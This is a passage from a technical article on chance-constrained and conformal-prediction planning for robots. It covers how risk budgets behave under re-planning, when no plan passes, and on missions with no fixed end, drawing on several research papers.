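New forecasts can still leave the robot without an acceptable plan. Suppose the robot and the pedestrian, both treated as points, are crossing a hall, with positions measured in centimetres from the left wall. At the start, the robot forecasts that the pedestrian will be at 200 at step 3, give or take 72, and plans to be at 280 at that step. One step later, the forecast for step 3 moves to 250, give or take 40. The robot's planned position is now within the pedestrian's forecast range, and if the robot has no time to go anywhere else, it has no acceptable plan.

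Stamouli and colleagues let the planner satisfy whichever forecast is least restrictive, latest or older. This is sound because one event makes all of the forecasts valid together. If the pedestrian will be between 128 and 272 and also between 210 and 290, they will be between 210 and 272, so 280 is still safe. Each new forecast can only shrink the area the robot must avoid. The old plan therefore always passes the new check, which gives recursive feasibility as long as the planner finds a plan at the start.

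The proof holds only if the robot ends up exactly where it planned to be, so it does not apply if the wheels slip. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* covers the opposite case, in which random disturbances affect the agent but the constraints are known in advance.

When the certificate fails, the rule can also permit every position in the hall, including the pedestrian's. If the new forecast had been 320, give or take 40, the two regions would not overlap, and the robot could detect that at least one forecast was wrong. But the rule would permit every position, because each lies outside at least one region. The guarantee would still hold, because such missions are among the 5% it excludes, but a real robot would need a separate rule for this case, such as braking.

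### Compared with dividing the limit

An earlier method, from *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022), splits the risk limit equally among the steps and adds up the shares with the union bound. With a 5% limit and 20 steps, the forecast for each step may fail with probability at most 0.25%. The safety proof uses only the one-step-ahead forecasts, because the robot checks each position one step before reaching it. The proof also assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step.

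Dividing the limit takes much more data. In the three-step example, each step's share is 1.67%, and the margin must be the largest of the 99 recorded errors for that step. With more than five steps, 99 recordings give no finite margin. For the delivery robot's 100 steps and 1% limit, the operators would need at least 9,999 recordings, compared with 99 for a single joint score.

Lindemann and colleagues ran into this problem. They simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians for 60 steps, but they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories, so they divided the 5% limit by 30, and the resulting certificate covers half of the mission. The car broke its safety constraint in one of 100 runs. In a smaller test with three pedestrians and 20 steps, the regions contained 498 of 500 new trajectories, although a 5% limit required only 475. Re-planning cut the average cost in that test by 11%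 compared with following the first plan to the end.

Stamouli and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated pedestrians with a 10% limit, using 610 trajectories for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Their regions contained 973 of the test trajectories, and the earlier method's regions contained 984. They conclude that their regions are tighter, but the difference is small and they measured coverage, not area. The 973 is also surprisingly high, because a joint score should cover very close to 90% of new trajectories, and with 610 calibration trajectories chance alone is unlikely to push that to 97%. Perhaps the count included only some of the forecasts, or the test trajectories were easier to predict.

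They found a clearer difference in one simulated mission. With the earlier method, the target looked safe at the start but unsafe at step 2, so the planner had no solution. With their method, the target stayed acceptable at every step they show.

How much a joint score improves on a divided limit depends on how often forecasts go badly wrong. With a 5% limit and 20 steps, a joint score uses the error that 95% of trajectories stay within, while a divided limit uses the error that 99.75% stay within. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) reports a larger improvement for pedestrians than for an F-16 aircraft, probably because the pedestrian forecasts had more extreme errors.

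Some newer systems still calibrate each step separately. For example, *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, guarantees its margins one step at a time. Cherenson and Panagou instead extend the joint score to teams. They give each class of robot one score per mission, because robots on the same mission affect one another's errors. Operators can also allow for some failures, for example by requiring only four out of five robots to track a target throughout.

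All of these joint scores require a mission of known length, because without a fixed end the operators would have to spread the risk budget over an unlimited number of steps.

### Testing the whole re-planning rule

Operators can also test the robot's complete behaviour instead of its forecasts. They fix the whole procedure in advance, including how the robot forecasts, when it re-plans, which plans it accepts and what it does if none passes. Then they run it on many independent missions and count the failures. The count reflects any risk that builds up through re-planning.

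If the true risk were 1%, the chance of 299 missions without a failure would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So if none of 299 missions fails, the operators can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%. If one fails, they need 473 missions for the same confidence.

*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) applies this to a robot that uses a language model to interpret corridor signs and delivery requests. The model can take most of a minute to answer on the robot's own computer, and meanwhile the robot follows a plan that the answer may overturn. The robot uses conformal margins to compute the latest moment it can brake without coming too close to a wall or a pedestrian. It brakes at that deadline unless a new plan has passed the same check.

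Iqbal simulated 1,500 missions for each policy, which is a rule for how long the model may reason. The targets were at most 3% close calls, 5% wrong decisions and 10% late arrivals. To pass, a policy had to do clearly better than each target, so it could make wrong decisions in only about 3.5% of its missions, for example. The test was this strict because Iqbal tried seven policies for each task and computing speed, and trying more policies makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. He added two more policies after the main round and reports them as exploratory, outside the guarantee.

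Full reasoning reduced wrong decisions from 25% to 1% for signs and from 37% to 2% for deliveries. But when the onboard computer was also processing camera images, full reasoning made too many missions late. Limiting reasoning to 256 tokens (roughly, word fragments) passed for signs, and three policies that set a limit for each request passed for deliveries.

The robot never hit anyone while it was moving, but the simulated pedestrians never gave way, and in 23% of the main missions one of them walked into the robot after it had stopped. Iqbal records these contacts separately and doesn't count them towards any of the three targets. A certificate for a whole mission covers only what its designer has defined as a failure, so this one doesn't cover these contacts. If they had counted as close calls, the average rate would have been far above 3%.

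The missions also have to match real use. When Iqbal ran the language model live on the onboard computer, the check rejected two to seven times as many new plans as it had in replays with recorded answers. The robot stopped more often, and the share of missions with a contact after stopping rose to 32%.

Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also judge a decision rule by running complete missions. A small spacecraft photographs a satellite from up to 100 viewpoints, each 50 metres away, and must stay outside a 30-metre safety sphere. After each move, a learned policy picks the next viewpoint from a noisy estimate of the spacecraft's position. They trained policies for five risk limits between 1% and 20% and ran each policy through 1,000 simulated inspections. The violation rate was within the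 limit for every policy. With a 2% limit it was 0.47%, compared with 1.14% for a planner that simply added five metres to the safety radius.

These rates are per move, not per mission. An inspection under the 2% limit takes about 25 moves, so a rate of 0.47% means roughly 0.12 violations per inspection. As many as 12% of inspections could therefore include at least one violation. Carer and Abdin report averages without a confidence test like Iqbal's. They could have used the same simulations to support a mission-wide certificate by counting the inspections with any violation and testing that number against a limit.

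Whole-mission testing works with any planner, even one that nobody can analyse. But it doesn't ensure that the robot always has an acceptable plan, and any change to the procedure requires a new test.

### When other people react

Conformal certificates assume that new missions resemble the recorded ones. If the operators record people on weekday mornings and send the robot out on a Saturday night, the ranking argument no longer applies. *When Environments Shift* (2026) builds prediction regions that stay valid when test and calibration conditions differ. However, its safety proof, like that of Lindemann and colleagues, assumes the planner finds a solution at every step.

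Both Lindemann and colleagues and Stamouli and colleagues also assume that the robot's actions don't change how the pedestrians move. Lindemann and colleagues think this is roughly true of a cautious car, but acknowledge that it can fail when a robot gets too close to someone.

Re-planning makes this assumption harder to defend. Suppose the recordings show people walking past a robot that always drives straight ahead. The new robot swerves when someone approaches, the person steps aside in response, and a forecast based on the recordings is wrong. Indirect feedback relies on planned moves having no effect on the forecast error, so once people react to the robot, the probability that the operators calculated at the start no longer holds.

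Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured the effect in simulations of three vehicles that all used conformal margins to avoid one another. After a single calibration, 40.4% of the vehicles' positions fell outside the forecast regions, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, only one of which used the margins, 0.3% of positions fell outside, against a target of 15%, and the vehicle using the margins was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck.

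Their remedy is to run the vehicles with the new margins, record what happens, recalibrate and repeat until the margins settle. In a test with three vehicles, with the forecasting program retrained each time, this lowered the figure to 7.1% and eliminated collisions. The guarantee applies only once the margins have settled. Without retraining, the margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit continued the process.

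Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want a guarantee at every round. They bound how far a change in the robot's plan can shift other people's paths, and widen the margin by that amount before using the new plan. If the present margin is r and the latest data support a smaller margin q, the next margin is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ),

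where κ is higher when people react more strongly to the robot and when the robot's plan depends more on the margin. In a simulation with drones, r started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.82 metres. After five rounds it was close to 1 metre.

In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, both versions of this method kept at least 90% of the pedestrian's paths inside the forecast region, as required. Recalibrating without the extra margin reduced coverage to almost zero in the early rounds, which made the certificate worthless. This doesn't mean the car hit the pedestrian nearly every time, since the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car.

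The method's main guarantee applies to a car that changes its plan only between missions, so it doesn't cover a robot that re-plans at every step while the people around it respond. Testing the whole re-planning rule can cover that case, but only if the people in the test react as real people would. Iqbal's simulated pedestrians satisfy the assumption that others don't react, but only because he designed them never to give way.

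## What a plan may do after bad news

A robot's conditional risk can rise far above its original limit even if no one made a mistake. Suppose the corridor at step 50 is busy in 5% of missions, and driving through it then carries a 10% risk. In the other 95%, the rest of the plan carries a 0.1% risk. The average risk after step 50 is 0.595%, and with the 0.4% from the first half, the whole mission comes to 0.993%, so the plan meets its 1% limit. Of 100,000 robots, 4,980 reach the corridor and find it busy. Each of them faces ten times the original limit, and 498 will fail if they all drive on. A much slower detour is also available, with a 4% risk.

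On the first view, the robot has to show that its risk from this point on is within 1%, and neither route meets that limit. The robot therefore needs a rule for what to do when no plan is acceptable.

On the second view, both routes are acceptable because the operators' 1% risk budget already allowed for a busy corridor. The robot takes the detour only if its objective gives enough weight to safety.

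On the third view, the robot compares any new plan with the 10% risk of its old one. Both the detour and driving on pass this test, so the rule doesn't require the detour, even though there would be about 300 fewer failures per 100,000 missions if every robot that found the corridor busy took it.

On the fourth view, the robot checks only whether a route keeps the required distance from the forecast positions of the people in the corridor. A route that keeps this distance passes no matter how crowded the corridor is, even if forecasts are less reliable in a crowd. The 1% is still an average over busy and quiet missions.

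Three of the four views can therefore allow a robot to take a known 10% risk. They limit the total number of failures, but not how unevenly the risk is spread across missions.

### How often the risk can rise that far

The total does limit how often this can happen. If re-planning never raises conditional risk, a mission that starts at 1% has at most a 10% chance of ever seeing its risk reach 10%. This follows from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, and the argument is short:

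1. Let a be the share of missions in which the risk ever reaches 10%, counting a failed mission as a risk of 100%.
2. Imagine that each of these robots stops re-planning when its risk first reaches 10% and follows its current plan to the end. At least 10% of them then fail, which is at least 0.1 × a of all missions.
3. No earlier change of plan raised the risk, so at most 1% of all missions fail.
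4. Therefore 0.1 × a is at most 1%, and a is at most 10%.

For any level c,

Pr(conditional risk ever reaches c) ≤ (risk at the start) / c.

If a mission's risk starts at 1%, it thus has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. In the corridor example, about 5.5% of missions reach a risk of 10%, including those that fail without ever meeting a busy corridor. The bound is exact for a mission whose only danger is a corridor that is busy 10% of the time and carries a 10% risk when busy.

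The bound fails if the agent resets its risk budget. An agent that takes a new 1% risk of failure on every action fails in 63% of 100-step missions, so its conditional risk reaches 100% in 63% of missions instead of 1%. Wang and Gros's rule also lets re-planning add some risk if the rule's factors are below 1, but the bound still holds if the total guaranteed risk replaces the starting risk. Their cart's failure probability was guaranteed to be at most 11.37%, so its conditional risk could reach 50% in at most 23% of missions.

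Operators who want to avoid large rises in risk can use the inequality to choose a starting limit. If they want at most one mission in 1,000 to face a 10% risk, a starting limit of 0.01% is low enough.

### A limit that holds at every moment

Requiring the risk to stay at or below 1% at every moment before a failure is stricter than requiring this only at the start. The plan for the rarely busy corridor meets the starting requirement but violates the stricter one in 5% of missions.

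With unbounded noise, the stricter promise may be impossible to keep. The robot beside the painted line, for example, needs an expected distance of at least 23.3 cm at the next step to keep its risk within 1%. If it can steer at most 10 cm sideways per step, it must already be at least 13.3 cm away. If a slip leaves it only 5 cm away, it can reach an expected distance of at most 15 cm, which carries a 6.7% risk, so no plan passes. Because a Gaussian slip has no maximum size, this can happen no matter how far from the line the robot was before the slip.

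A risk limit judged only from the start of a mission can be easier to meet. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* shows that even an endless mission with unbounded noise can meet such a limit, but the probability of the first violation happening at a given step has to fall fast enough over time.

### Which state the limit refers to

Köhler and colleagues trace the difference between robust-stochastic control and indirect feedback to the state from which each calculates the probability of a violation. The first uses the state one step back, while the second uses the state at the start of the mission. Because researchers had developed the two methods for different kinds of noise, they compare them on systems with bounded disturbances, where both work. On these systems, both methods always have an acceptable plan, meet their stagewise limits,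 and guarantee a long-run average cost no higher than that of the linear feedback rule on which they are built.

Indirect feedback is the worse choice when the required probability is close to 100%. At exactly 100%, both methods use worst-case margins, but indirect feedback always leaves room for the worst error that could have built up since the start, even when the robot measures a small error. Robust-stochastic control resets its path to the measured state, so it benefits whenever disturbances are milder than the worst case.

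Robust-stochastic control is worse when worst cases are much larger than typical ones, particularly if the system has to stay near a limit. Its margins may then exclude the target.

Köhler and colleagues demonstrated both problems on a simulated system in which a disturbance takes several steps to affect the position. In the first test, the system had to stay near zero, and its position could exceed a limit of 0.1 30% of the time. With the best linear feedback rule, the margin for indirect feedback took up about 90% of the distance between the target and the limit. The robust-stochastic margin was more than 15 times that distance, so that controller needed a more aggressive feedback rule to work.

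In the second test, the aim was to get as close to the limit as possible, with violations allowed 10% of the time. The table also includes Köhler and colleagues' proposed compromise, which uses the state from M steps earlier. M was 35 in the first test and 2 in the second.

| Method | Test 1: cost relative to the best linear rule | Test 1: violations | Test 2: average distance below the limit | Test 2: violations |
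|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect feedback | 1.00 | 27.08% | 0.0171 | 9.485% |
| M-step method | 1.09 | 5.75% | 0.0041 | 0.008% |
| Robust-stochastic control | 1.20 | 0.00% | 0.0006 | 0.005% |

Indirect feedback used most of the permitted violations in both tests, but this helped it only in the first. In the second, it stayed much farther from the limit on average than the robust-stochastic controller and still violated it far more often. Its fixed margin had to cover errors accumulated since the start, so the position varied widely. The robust-stochastic controller could stay right next to the limit because it used each new measurement to correct its path and because a single disturbance hardly moved the position in one step.

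The M-step method resets its planned path to the measured state every M steps and assumes the worst only for disturbances before the latest M. Under robust-stochastic control, the robot near a wall needed margins of 3, 7 and 9 cm for the next three steps. If 4.5 cm covers the combined effect of two disturbances with the required probability, setting M = 2 reduces the margins to 3, 4.5 and 6.5 cm. Only the third margin then includes a worst-case allowance, which covers the oldest of the three disturbances.

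A reset could leave the robot without an acceptable plan, so the method keeps two planned paths, one from the latest reset and one from the reset before it. The robot checks the steps it plans to take before the next reset against the older path, and later steps against the newer one. The rest of the old plan therefore still passes the check after a reset.

After bad news, M sets how long the robot's extra risk may last. Whatever state the robot is in now, its risk of a violation M steps later is within the limit. With M = 1, the limit applies again at the next step. With indirect feedback, the limit may never apply to the risk from the robot's actual state, because the guarantee always covers the risk as calculated from the start.

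Köhler and colleagues also suggest using different states for different constraints. For example, hard limits on a motor could use the measured state, and probability limits on position could use an earlier one.

These results don't show what the delivery robot should do in the busy corridor. Both tests applied their limits to each stage separately, and the simulated system kept running after each violation. Also, because the disturbances were bounded, none of the three methods ever ran out of acceptable plans.

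### When no plan passes

An agent with no acceptable plan must still act. It can relax the constraints, raise the permitted risk, follow a fallback plan or take the least risky option.

Widening the constraints and raising the permitted risk can lead to the same action. In either case, the robot 5 cm from the painted line should steer away as hard as it can, which gives it an expected distance of 15 cm from the line. If the planner widens the constraint, the operators learn that the robot has a 99% chance of being no more than 8.3 cm over the line. If the planner raises the permitted risk, they learn that the robot has a 6.7% chance of being over the line at all. The 6.7% figure is more useful when crossing the line causes the damage, and the 8.3 cm figure is more useful when a small overshoot is harmless.

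The two responses can lead to different plans when the agent must trade off several constraints or steps. A planner that minimizes widening might accept a high chance of many small violations to avoid a deep one, while one that minimizes risk might do the opposite.

*A randomized relaxation method to ensure feasibility in stochastic control*, by Deori, Garatti and Prandini, describes a planner that widens the constraints in two stages. Ignoring performance, it first finds the smallest widening that makes the problem solvable. It then fixes the widening at that value and looks for the plan that performs best. If the original problem has a solution, the first stage returns a widening of zero. An earlier version of the method combined both aims in a single objective, as Fiacchini and colleagues do in their scheme for fixing flat tyres. Deori and colleagues found that this made the weight on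 widening hard to choose, and that the planner sometimes widened constraints unnecessarily. Using two stages also lets operators inspect the widening before they accept the plan.

The probability bound that accompanies a raised limit can be too loose to be useful. Fiacchini and colleagues calculate it with Chebyshev's inequality. In their cart example, the safe region has a radius of 12.10, and the bound exceeds 100% if the nominal state one step ahead is inside the region but less than about 0.35 from its edge. The plan might still be fairly safe, but the calculation can't show it.

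*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) describes a more disciplined way to raise the permitted risk. It puts a limit on a sum of violation probabilities in which later ones count for less. At each step, the controller works out the latest disturbance from the measured state, updates its previous plan to match, and sets the limit to the lowest value that keeps the problem solvable. As in Wang and Gros's rule, the previous plan determines how much risk the next one may take.

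A fallback plan needs no new limit if the original certificate already covers it. Driving through the busy corridor is part of the robot's first plan, so its 10% risk is already counted in the 0.993%. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* likewise falls back on the rest of the old plan, and its guarantee for the whole trajectory still holds. However, a fallback plan may keep the operators' promise and still be a poor response to what the robot now knows, such as when a much safer detour is available.

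Choosing the least risky option corrects that. If the robot includes its old plan in the search, the option it chooses can't be riskier than the old plan, so the total risk can't rise. The delivery robot would take the 4% detour. But a robot that always minimizes risk after bad news may wait in a doorway until the corridor empties and miss its delivery. A planner could instead look for the fastest plan that is at least as safe as the fallback, as Wang and Gros's rule does when its factors equal 1.

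### Guaranteeing a plan most of the time

Designers can also try to make such situations rare. *Joint chance-constrained model predictive control with probabilistic resolvability* (Ono, 2012) replaces recursive feasibility with a weaker property, probabilistic resolvability, which means that if the controller has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at future steps with a certain probability. Ono's algorithm guarantees both this property and a limit on the probability of any violation within a finite horizon.

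*Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) gives a probabilistic guarantee for one step ahead. The designer picks a region that contains the next disturbance with probability 1 − p, then plans as if every disturbance will fall inside it. If a plan exists now, one will exist at the next step with probability at least 1 − p.

The robot beside the line must therefore aim for a wider margin than the safety limit requires. It needs to be at least 13.3 cm from the line at each step to have an acceptable plan for the next. To make that 99% likely, its expected distance has to be 36.6 cm, instead of the 23.3 cm that would satisfy the safety limit alone.

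The risk allowed by the one-step guarantee accumulates over a mission, just as it does when a risk limit is reset at each step. If the robot may lose its last acceptable plan with a 1% probability at each step, the guaranteed chance of having one throughout a 100-step mission is only 0.99^100, or 37%. Raising that to 99% requires a probability of about 0.01% per step, and therefore wider margins. An agent that runs out of acceptable plans has not necessarily failed. The outcome depends on what it does next, so a probabilistically resolvable controller still needs a response for those cases.

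In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties* (Li, Li and He, 2021), the planner normally starts its nominal path within a set region around the measured state. A soft constraint lets it start farther away at a penalty, so it always finds a plan. When it starts farther away, however, the error already exceeds what the margins allow for, so the plan's safety no longer follows from the robot's real position.

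### When the limit follows an estimate

Whenever no plan in its current search tree meets the risk limit, RAlph, the tree-search planner of Brázdil and colleagues, raises the limit to the lowest risk achievable in that tree. They say this can happen because no such plan exists or because the risk estimates are imprecise and too pessimistic, and the planner responds the same way in both cases.

With exact estimates, a mission that starts within its limit should never need this step. After each outcome, RAlph leaves itself whatever the safest course in the other outcomes would not have used. For the robot with 0.602% left, a quiet corridor would have required at least 0.1% in 95% of cases. Finding the corridor busy therefore leaves it with

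(0.602% − 95% × 0.1%) / 5% ≈ 10.1%,

which is more than enough for the 4% detour. In general, if some plan met the limit before the robot looked, this update always leaves at least the lowest achievable risk afterwards. If no plan meets the limit later on, the estimates must have changed.

The risk estimates may have risen because the earlier ones were too low. In that case the danger is real, the robot can't get back within its risk limit, and the best it can do is take the least risky option.

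But the new estimates may be too high. Suppose the robot has 0.602% left at step 50, and the lowest achievable risk is 0.1%, but RAlph estimates it at 1.5%. RAlph then raises the limit to 1.5%. After a few more simulations, the estimate falls back to 0.1%, but the limit stays at 1.5%, and the robot can use the difference to drive faster. Its total risk is then 0.4% + 99.6% × 1.5%, or about 1.9%, compared with 1.4% after a full reset. The limit has risen even though nothing in the corridor has changed, and there is no record that the robot received a new allowance.

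Such errors don't cancel out, because an estimate that is too high can raise the limit, and RAlph has no step that reverses the increase when the estimate improves. During training, RAlph treats a raised limit as a sign of excessive pessimism, and when it explores in that situation, it chooses actions without regard to the risk constraint. That may be a sensible way to correct bad estimates in a simulator, but it would be dangerous on a real robot.

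A planner can avoid the problem by separating its choice of action from its record of the remaining budget. If no plan fits within 0.602%, it takes the least risky plan it can find but leaves the budget at 0.602%. When the estimate falls back to 0.1%, the planner must again stay within 0.602%. If the danger turns out to be real, the record shows how far the robot has exceeded its budget.

### Evidence that would decide between the responses

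Guo and Wang's fault-recovery planner provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. Under the worst fault, it failed far more often when it had no certified fallback plan and had to take the least risky plan it could find. This suggests that having a good plan ready matters more than searching for one after bad news arrives. But Guo and Wang's agents had limited resources and could lose the chance to recover by acting too late, so the difference may be smaller for a robot that can stop and wait.

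A better test would collect the states in which no plan passes, then run each response from those states, with the same random disturbances, until the mission ends. It should count failures both among these missions and among all missions, because a response can help the robots in trouble while allowing the others too much risk. It would also need many runs. If the corridor is busy in 5% of missions, 1,000 missions produce only about 50 such cases, and a detour with a 4% chance of failure would fail in about two of them.

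Researchers should also test why no plan passed. They could repeat the search from the same state with, say, 100 times as many simulations. If they then find an acceptable plan, the problem was the search or the risk estimate, and raising the limit would have been a mistake. Brázdil and colleagues report RAlph's overall failure rates but not how often it raised its limit, so readers can't tell from their results how many increases were due to estimation error.

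Experiments can't determine whether an average risk of 1% justifies accepting a 10% risk in one mission. That depends partly on who bears the risk. A fleet owner may care only about how many robots they lose in a year, while a person in the busy corridor has reason to care about the robot coming towards them now.

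## Missions with no fixed end

Many agents have no last step. A heating controller runs until someone switches it off, and a delivery robot that finishes one trip soon starts another. This matters less for the first two views, which mostly limit the risk at each step and can do so indefinitely. But Wang and Gros's rule and joint conformal scores, which can enforce a mission-wide limit, both work only if the mission ends.

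### When a lifetime limit is impossible

Suppose that, whatever the agent does, each step carries a risk of at least p, given that it has survived so far. Its chance of surviving n steps is then at most

(1 − p)^n,

which falls to zero as n grows. If p is 0.01%, the agent uses up a 1% lifetime budget in about 100 steps, and its chance of surviving 100,000 steps is below 0.005%. Better accounting can't help, because the argument holds for every possible plan.

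The standard case is unbounded noise in a bounded safe region. Fiacchini and colleagues note that such noise almost surely drives the state out of any bounded set eventually, and how soon depends on the size of the region. Suppose a robot drives down the middle of a corridor, can steer back to the centre at every step, and slips sideways by a Gaussian distance with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

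| Distance from the centre to each wall | Lowest possible risk per step | Time until a 1% budget runs out, at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.006% | under 3 minutes |
| 60 cm | 0.0000002% | 59 days |
| 100 cm | about 10⁻²³ | about 20 trillion years |

A lifetime limit is mathematically impossible in all three corridors, but this is a practical problem only in the first two. In the widest corridor, faults that the noise model omits are far more likely to end the mission than a slip of ten standard deviations.

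Unbounded noise alone doesn't rule out a lifetime limit on risk. For example, a robot with a painted line on one side and open floor on the other can keep moving away from the line, so its risk per step can keep falling.

### Allowances that shrink

An agent can keep a lifetime limit d if its risks at successive steps have a finite sum. One way is to allow step k a risk of

6d / (π²k²).

These shares add up to d, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With d = 1%, the agent may take a 0.6% risk at step 1, 0.006% at step 10 and 0.00006% at step 100. The robot in the narrowest corridor can't stay within its share after step 9, because even its lowest possible risk is higher.

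The margin needed by the robot beside the painted line depends on what the designer knows about the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, with the long-run error of 11.5 cm from the earlier example, the margin has to grow to 56 cm by step 100 and only 89 cm by step one million. If the designer knows only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality requires 148 metres at step 100 and about 1,480 km at step one million, so the robot would have to stop working long before then.

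Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use shrinking allowances for a learning system that repeatedly modifies itself. Here a failure means adopting a change that is not an improvement. Each proposed change must pass a fresh statistical test, and the k-th test is allowed an error probability of d/[k(k + 1)]. These allowances also add up to d, so the chance of ever adopting a non-improvement is at most d if each test is valid.

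The tests soon become hard to pass. If the total allowed error rate is 5%, the tenth test is allowed an error rate of only 0.045%. In one simulated setting with at most 512 observations per test, the chance of recognising a real but small improvement was 28.7% at a 5% error rate and 4.6% at 0.045%. More data can make up for this. By a formula in the same paper for a simpler test, recognising an improvement of that size 90% of the time takes about 2,400 observations in the first test and about 9,900 in the millionth.

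*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) finds that improvement nearly stops when a gate judges every change from a fixed set of measurements and safe and unsafe changes can look alike. If the permitted error shrinks like 1/k², or any other power of k with a finite sum, the expected number of useful changes the gate ever accepts is finite. Schedules that shrink more slowly can avoid this result, but there is still a limit on what a gate can achieve in a given number of steps. In Scrivens's example, the error rates add up to 1.0 over a million proposals, and even the best gate would accept only about 87 of a million safe changes. If the rates add up to 0.01 instead, the same formula gives about two. A checker that accepts only changes it can prove safe has no such limit, and would accept about 500,000 if it could prove half of them safe.

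An agent can also reduce its risk by asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that when mistakes can be irreparable, an agent in general either keeps asking its mentor forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is learnable in a standard sense, both the rate of asking and the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor approach zero as missions get longer.

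*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires the total extra chance of catastrophe to approach zero, not just the average per step. The guarantee compares missions of different lengths, so it doesn't imply that a single endless run becomes safer over time.

Shrinking allowances suit irreversible failures, as long as the agent really can become safer through more space, more data or better advice.

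### Giving distant failures less weight

The discounted limit that Yan, Goulart and Cannon use in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* is

Pr(violation at step 0) + γ Pr(violation at step 1) + γ² Pr(violation at step 2) + … ≤ e,

where γ is between 0 and 1. Under persistent noise, the undiscounted sum would grow without limit and no plan could satisfy it. The weights, however, add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted sum is always finite, which is why the controller can always find a limit that it can meet.

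With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a risk limit of e = 1%, an agent may run a 0.01% risk at every step forever, so it can be almost certain to fail eventually without exceeding the limit. It could even violate the safety constraint at every step from step 917 onwards and still be within the limit. Over time, Yan and colleagues' controller approaches the one they would use without a safety constraint.

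Discounting also changes how the budget carries over. Today's limit has to cover today's violation probability plus γ times the average limit tomorrow, so

average limit tomorrow ≤ (limit today − violation probability today) / γ.

This resembles the remaining-budget rule, except that the unused risk budget grows over time. With γ = 0.99, the budget of an agent that takes no risk can double in 69 steps.

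If a mission continues after each step with probability γ, and ends only for reasons unrelated to safety, the discounted sum is the expected number of violations before it ends. A γ of 0.99 describes missions that last 100 steps on average. The chance of such an ending is the only good reason to discount irreversible failures. If the agent will run for years, discounting gives almost no weight to most of the people the agent will endanger. Discounting is easier to defend for repairable failures, when early ones do more harm than later ones.

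### Limiting how often violations happen

Limits on the frequency of violations suit repairable failures. A European standard, for example, allows a building's temperature to be outside the comfort range 5% of the time, or 438 hours a year. Shi and Jones distinguish two versions of such a limit. If V is the number of violations in the first t steps and α the permitted rate, the stricter version requires

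V / t ≤ α at every step t,

while the looser one requires this only in the long run. With α = 5%, the stricter version rules out any violation before step 20.

Their controller in effect keeps a running balance of allowed violations. Each step adds α and each violation subtracts 1, so when α is 5%, it takes 20 steps to allow one violation. When the balance is too low to cover another, the controller chooses an action that keeps the next state within its limits under the worst possible disturbance, which requires disturbances to have a known maximum size. The looser version allows some violations in advance. If it allows ten, the violation rate after t steps is at most α + 10/t, which for the same α is 15% at step 100 and 5.1% at step 10,000.

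Even when failures can be repaired, operators may need to limit how many violations occur close together. If a building has gone nine years without being too cold, a 5% limit on the total share of time it can be too cold would allow 173 such days in a row.

### A region with no risk

When failures are irreversible and the mission has no end, the agent can instead head for a region where it can stay without any risk. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems that follow a fixed rule, have a bounded safe region and face random disturbances from a known, bounded range. They prove that the chance of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting point unless the safe region contains such a risk-free region, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves under any of those disturbances.

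If there is such a set, the system runs a risk only on the way to it. Suppose it needs at most K steps to get there, and each step goes as required with probability at least 1 − ε. Then

Pr(safe for ever) ≥ (1 − ε)^K.

With ε = 3%, the guarantee is 97% for one step, 86% for five and 63% for 15. In one example, the zero-risk set covered a tenth of the safe region, but the method gave some lifetime guarantee for 87% of the region. From one starting point the guarantee was 94%, while a bound that counted a 3% risk at every step of the mission approached zero after about 100 steps. A 99% guarantee with K = 15 would require an ε of about 0.07% and, by the paper's formula, about 45 times as many noise samples.

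For the delivery robot, the zero-risk region might be its charging dock. The robot has to turn back while its remaining budget covers the journey. If each step of work carries a 0.01% risk and the journey back carries up to 0.2%, a 1% budget allows about 80 steps of work. Once docked, the robot is safe for ever, but it makes no more deliveries. This promise is therefore most useful when the agent can keep working inside the region, perhaps more slowly.

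An agent that keeps leaving the region gets no lifetime guarantee from it. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulate a racing car that doesn't know how much grip its tyres have. Every plan ends with the car slowly following the centre of the track, which they assume it can do safely for ever. The car tests each plan in 1,000 simulations and, in the main test, accepts it if a statistical upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. The car soon re-plans, and the next plan gets a new 5%. Naveed and colleagues state that their certificate gives no joint guarantee across re-planning steps. Their planner does keep a cumulative budget over unlimited re-planning, but that budget limits the predicted cost of manoeuvres that help the car learn about its grip, not the risk of failure.

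### A new budget for each period

Operators can also authorise risk for a fixed period and decide again when it ends. If each of n periods has a limit of d, the total risk can reach

1 − (1 − d)^n.

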